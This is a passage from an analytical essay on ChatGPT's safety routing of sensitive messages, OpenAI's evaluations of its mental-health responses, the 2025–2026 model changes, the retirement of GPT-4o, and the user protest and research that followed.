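The detector flags 1,142 people, and only about one in eight of them is in the group it is meant to identify. The router sorts single messages, and the share of correct flags is lower for those. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. With the same accuracy, a detector would flag about 48 of every 100,000 messages correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so roughly one flag in 22 would be correct.

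Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 wrongly flagged users, fewer than the 143 correctly flagged. But a stricter detector usually misses more real cases, and OpenAI had just admitted that its classifiers underestimated severity. Everything in the August post supported flagging more. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off in a footnote to its October results, comparing it to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. The same arithmetic applies to routing, although the footnote was about measuring risky conversations.

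Whether 999 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. If each means only one slightly stiff reply, they seem worth accepting to reach 143 people who might be planning suicide, provided that the other model really does help them. But the false alarms repeatedly affect the same group, people who talk to ChatGPT about their feelings. Under Turley's broader trigger, many of these wouldn't count as mistakes, because a message about a breakup is on an emotional topic.

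### The October update and its tests

On 3 October OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to recognize distress, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services. According to OpenAI, the new version did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on sensitive messages, so the router would now send those messages to Instant, which answers faster, if the user had chosen Auto or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. The entry does not cover users who had selected a reasoning model, who presumably stayed with it.

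This reversed the September plan after a month. OpenAI had justified the routing by citing the advantages of reasoning, but it now sent the messages to a model that doesn't reason at length. Better training may well have made Instant as good as Thinking at handling them, but OpenAI gave no figures comparing the two. The change also made the routing matter less for most people, because a user on Auto would often have got Instant anyway. Users who had picked GPT-4o still got a different model.

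OpenAI published its results on 27 October, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. The company tested three areas:

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
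| August GPT-5, share of responses meeting OpenAI's standard | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| October GPT-5, same test | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in substandard responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that 0.07% of them would be 560,000 people and 0.15% would be 1.2 million. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare events could greatly alter the estimates.

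To produce the test scores, OpenAI ran more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and had software grade the answers. It chose conversations likely to draw out bad responses, so the August model's score of 27% doesn't show how often it failed people with these symptoms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. This put the August model at a disadvantage, because similar models had already got some of the questions wrong.

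The figures from real traffic fit this explanation. On the psychosis and mania test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, but in real conversations they fell by an estimated 65%. That is still a large improvement, but it measures compliance with OpenAI's own guidelines, which the company also used to train the model, and not whether anyone felt or fared better. The update also slightly lowered accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions, from 46% to 44%.

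The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because the raters had relevant training. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found improvements over GPT-4o in every area. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which is only moderately good for a choice between "desirable" and "undesirable". OpenAI reported the improvements only as relative falls. A 52% fall could mean going from 40 bad answers in 100 to about 19, or from 4 to about 2, and the first would be a much stronger reason to override someone's choice of model.

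None of these results isolates the effect of routing. The August and October scores come from two versions of the same fast model, tested on the same conversations, so they measure the effect of retraining. The traffic figure for suicide and self-harm reflects both the new model and "additional safeguards", which may include the router, and OpenAI did not separate their effects.

The comparison with GPT-4o is the most relevant, because after 3 October the router was replacing GPT-4o's answers with the new GPT-5's. It suggests how much better an answer might be when the router correctly moves a message. But the full 52% improvement on suicide and self-harm would apply only if the router moved every relevant message. If it caught four in five, the improvement would shrink to about 42%. The clinicians' ratings also don't count false alarms.

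OpenAI could measure this more directly without putting anyone at risk. It could take messages that the router had moved, generate answers from the model the user had selected, and ask clinicians to compare them with the answers the user received, without knowing which model wrote which. Including a sample of messages that the router had not moved would show how many it missed.

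## The router's withdrawal for free users and the retirement of GPT-4o, December 2025 to December 2026

On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI stopped the router from choosing reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the Go plan, which cost about $5 a month. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant, a new fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months.

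### Why free users lost automatic reasoning

OpenAI said in its release notes that it was making the change "to maximize choice". This is an odd reason, because the change removed an automatic option, and the notes describe choosing Thinking by hand as something free users could "still" do. The company gave WIRED a better reason, saying that feedback from free and Go users showed they preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarized WIRED's report, noted that OpenAI treats daily active users as a key measure of success.

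These explanations are compatible, since people who give up on a slow answer and don't come back the next day are also showing a preference. The source's account is more specific and less flattering to OpenAI, but it depends on one unnamed person.

The router had led more free users to use reasoning models. Altman reported in August 2025 that the share of free users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Some of them may have picked GPT-5 Thinking by hand because it was new, so the router may not account for the whole increase. But for most of these users, ChatGPT had started reasoning without being asked, and they had to wait longer for answers.

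Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the question and the person. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer to a hard question from 40% to 80% but makes no difference to an easy one. If the router is 60% sure that a question is hard, switching to the reasoning model adds 24 percentage points on average (60% of 40). Someone checking a tax calculation would probably wait two minutes for that improvement, but someone settling an argument in a pub probably wouldn't, even if the question were just as hard. The router could estimate difficulty from the message, but it had much less information about the user's patience.

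A button solves this problem for people who know what it does. Most free users apparently didn't know or didn't care, since under 1% of them used reasoning on a given day before the router arrived. The December change most hurts people who would have waited for a better answer but don't know they can get one. The Decoder argued that OpenAI should teach users about this option instead of giving in to their impatience. I think it has a point, because a count of daily users includes people who believed a quick, wrong answer as well as those who got a correct one.

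The Decoder pointed out that cost may also have mattered, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason. Both cost and OpenAI's stated reason are consistent with keeping the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who help pay for the computing and may be more willing to wait.

A smaller change in January 2026 gives some support to the explanation that users disliked waiting. OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its Standard and Light settings because "users prefer faster responses". It accidentally shortened the time at the Extended setting too, and restored it on 4 February. So OpenAI found that even users of a reasoning model wanted faster answers, although shorter thinking also saves the company money.

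### From Auto to a thinking slider

Auto became steadily less prominent for Plus and Pro subscribers. On 17 March 2026 OpenAI reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved Auto into a settings panel as "Auto-switch to Thinking". In June it replaced the Thinking options with levels called Medium, High and Extra High, and let users choose in settings whether Instant would switch to Medium when a question needed it. On 14 September it ended automatic switching from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro.

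By then OpenAI had partly carried out the plan it announced at the GPT-5 launch to merge its fast and reasoning models into one. In August 2026 it put Instant and Thinking on a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for Plus and Pro users, with a slider to set how much thought went into each response, as 9to5Mac reported. GPT-6 Sol replaced it in October and covers every level from Instant to Extra High. The Pro level still uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra, and free users get a smaller model, Luna, with a Think button for harder questions.

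But Altman had also promised systems that would know when to think for a long time, and in ordinary chats users again make that decision themselves. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, asking a Plus or Pro model to "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level. Automatic switching is still available to business customers as an option called "Higher intelligence".

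OpenAI has kept some automatic choices that make ChatGPT faster. Since April 2026, a feature called Fast answers has responded to common factual questions without consulting the user's past chats or memory, when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. Users can turn it off. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking and add more later. If users can read something useful in the first few seconds, they might eventually resent the wait less when ChatGPT keeps working.

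### Sensitive conversations after the December change

The Decoder also reported that the December change ended safety routing for free users. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

Free users lost less than the router's withdrawal suggests, because since 3 October 2025 OpenAI had been sending sensitive messages from Auto to GPT-5 Instant rather than to a reasoning model. A free user in distress would therefore have got an Instant model both before and after the December change, unless they had chosen Thinking. The important question for that user is whether GPT-5.2 Instant responded at least as well as its predecessor, and the evidence for that comes from OpenAI's own tests.

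The router stayed active for Plus and Pro subscribers. This mattered most to those who had selected GPT-4o, because safety routing could still replace its answers with another model's. OpenAI ended ordinary automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September 2026, but said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", and repeated this on its help page in October. By November OpenAI had deleted the page's whole paragraph about switching, including that sentence, so the deletion is only weak evidence that safety routing has ended.

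OpenAI did not say in these notices which topics still trigger a switch or which model takes over. Because GPT-6 Sol now covers most of the slider, a switch might change only how long the same model thinks. Users would probably notice that much less than a change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced another approach to sensitive chats, called "safety summaries". These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises, such as suicide, self-harm or violence toward others. For example, someone might write on Monday that they want to die and on Wednesday ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller. The second question looks ordinary on its own, but with a note from Monday,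 the model can answer more carefully and point the person toward help.

This addresses a weakness of routing message by message, which can miss a danger that builds up slowly. It might prevent some false alarms too, because context can show that an alarming phrase was a joke or a line from a novel. It also doesn't require the change of model that had annoyed GPT-4o's users.

OpenAI's test results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the company again reported only relative changes, without the starting rates. In long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were in an earlier conversation, the improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52% respectively. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.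 A mistaken summary of someone's mental health could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with them, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention any way for users to read or correct the summaries.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities, that users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety or the lawsuits over GPT-4o as a reason.

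The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it, because free users could not select it. If OpenAI counted free users in the total and, for illustration, one user in 20 was paying, then 2% of paying users were choosing GPT-4o every day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 800,000 people, although the number on any one day would be lower. Safety routing may also have driven some users away from GPT-4o, since it was less worth choosing if another model kept answering their emotional messages. Still, the figure supports OpenAI's claim that most people had moved on.

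TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) noted that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August 2025. Users got 15 days. OpenAI could reply that they had known since August that the model might go, and that it had stayed in ChatGPT for six months after GPT-5 replaced it. But a vague warning doesn't help anyone plan, and OpenAI soon gave more notice for other models. In May 2026 it gave users 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, and in June it wrote that models would generally stay for 90 days after a successor arrived. It's hard to see why OpenAI gave the shortest notice of the three for GPT-4o, the only one whose removal had already caused a protest.

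Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI also said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that developers could still use the retired models through the API, and it promised advance notice before retiring any of them there.

The API was of limited help to GPT-4o's admirers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version that ChatGPT used, on 17 February, four days after the retirement. Developers could still use dated snapshots, which are frozen copies of a model, but the newest was from November 2024. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times since then, so people who moved to the API to keep talking to it would have found an older version than the one they knew.

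Some protesters therefore asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Anyone with powerful enough computers could then keep running GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it. OpenAI had already released the weights of two other models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two days before it removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

Releasing GPT-4o for others to run would have been the most complete solution for users who wanted permanent access. But OpenAI could not have added safety routing to copies it did not run, or withdrawn them if they harmed someone, which is a serious objection for a model at the center of a wrongful-death lawsuit. A paid archive, in which OpenAI kept running the model with its own safeguards, would avoid that problem, but OpenAI would have to pay for the computing and the protesters would still have to trust the company.

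### What the protesters demanded

The protest grew again after the January announcement, and posting under #keep4o was at its heaviest around the retirement in February. Wu collected 61,846 original posts from X, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. This is a much larger sample than Lai's, which covered only the first week or so. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 27,560 made at least one demand:

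| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability, such as explanations and responses from OpenAI | 46% |
| Keeping or restoring access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to interventions in the model's behavior, such as routing | 21% |
| More user control over the choice of model | 20% |
| An end to the stigmatizing of GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Recognition of rights and welfare, of users or of AI | 12% |
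| A fairer transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, including released weights | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

A post could make several demands, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Many users wanted OpenAI to explain itself as well as bring the model back. 15,947 posts made other demands without asking for access, while 5,132 asked only for access. The difference is partly because paying users had GPT-4o for about six of the eight months, when they had more reason to complain about routing than to ask for a model they could still select.

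Two earlier events help explain the demand for an end to stigma. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. In November 2025 roon, the pseudonymous poster who had suspected GPT-4o of writing its own defense, wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Wu identifies roon as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. The post was later deleted, but it would not have reassured people who already thought the company despised them.

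Wu found that 39% of posts opposing interventions argued that the alternatives were inadequate and 30% cited the model's style or the quality of its answers, while only 15% appealed to users' rights. Among posts demanding more control over the choice of model, half appealed to rights. Many people therefore seem to have disliked routing mainly because they got a worse answer, and might have minded less if they had liked talking to the other model. The first group of posts also includes complaints about hidden settings and safety rules, so these figures are not about routing alone.

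Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories, so all of these results depend on how well it did so. The reliability checks were unfinished and covered only the reasons in 200 posts, not the demands. For the six main reasons, a human researcher's agreement with the majority of five AI models was moderate to good, ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

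The four-point gap between accountability and access could therefore come from coding errors. The gap between access and released weights is probably real, although Wu's method may undercount the campaign for weights because it allowed each post at most two demands besides access. People who posted a lot also have more influence on the percentages, since the accounts averaged almost ten posts each.

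### Whether newer models lack empathy

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving three models the same 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and self-harm. A clinical psychologist designed the conversations, each with ten messages from the user. Every model went through each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 responses. An automated judge, itself a language model, then scored them from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Three of those matter most here:

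| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newer models scored slightly higher on empathy, but the differences were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115). Keeman and Keeman concluded that users had mistaken a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. GPT-4o was cautious about giving advice but missed some crises, while GPT-5-mini detected more crises but sometimes said too much.

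This conclusion goes too far, because the study did not test the models the protesters were complaining about. GPT-4o's successors in ChatGPT were the fast GPT-5 model and later versions of Instant. Keeman and Keeman call GPT-5-mini the default for free users, but free users had been getting GPT-5.2 Instant by default since December. The researchers also tested GPT-4o through the API, where its behavior may have differed from the version in ChatGPT.

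Another problem was that Keeman and Keeman told every model to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". If GPT-4o was warm without being told and its successors were not, this instruction would hide the difference that users had noticed. The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, with a median of 9 for all three models, which left little room to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. The judge's definition of empathy covered recognizing and validating feelings, which a model could do well while still lacking the playfulness or flattery that people missed. No users rated the responses, so the study can't establish what they had perceived.

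The crisis detection results are more convincing, because the differences were larger and fit what OpenAI's clinicians had found in October 2025. In random pairings of conversations from the two models, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-4o on crisis detection 36 percentage points more often than it lost. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o had the same 36-point advantage on advice safety, where it scored 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64 in the conversation about panic attacks. A person who wanted ChatGPT to listen without telling them what to do might reasonably have preferred GPT-4o, even though it was worse at noticing when someone was in danger.
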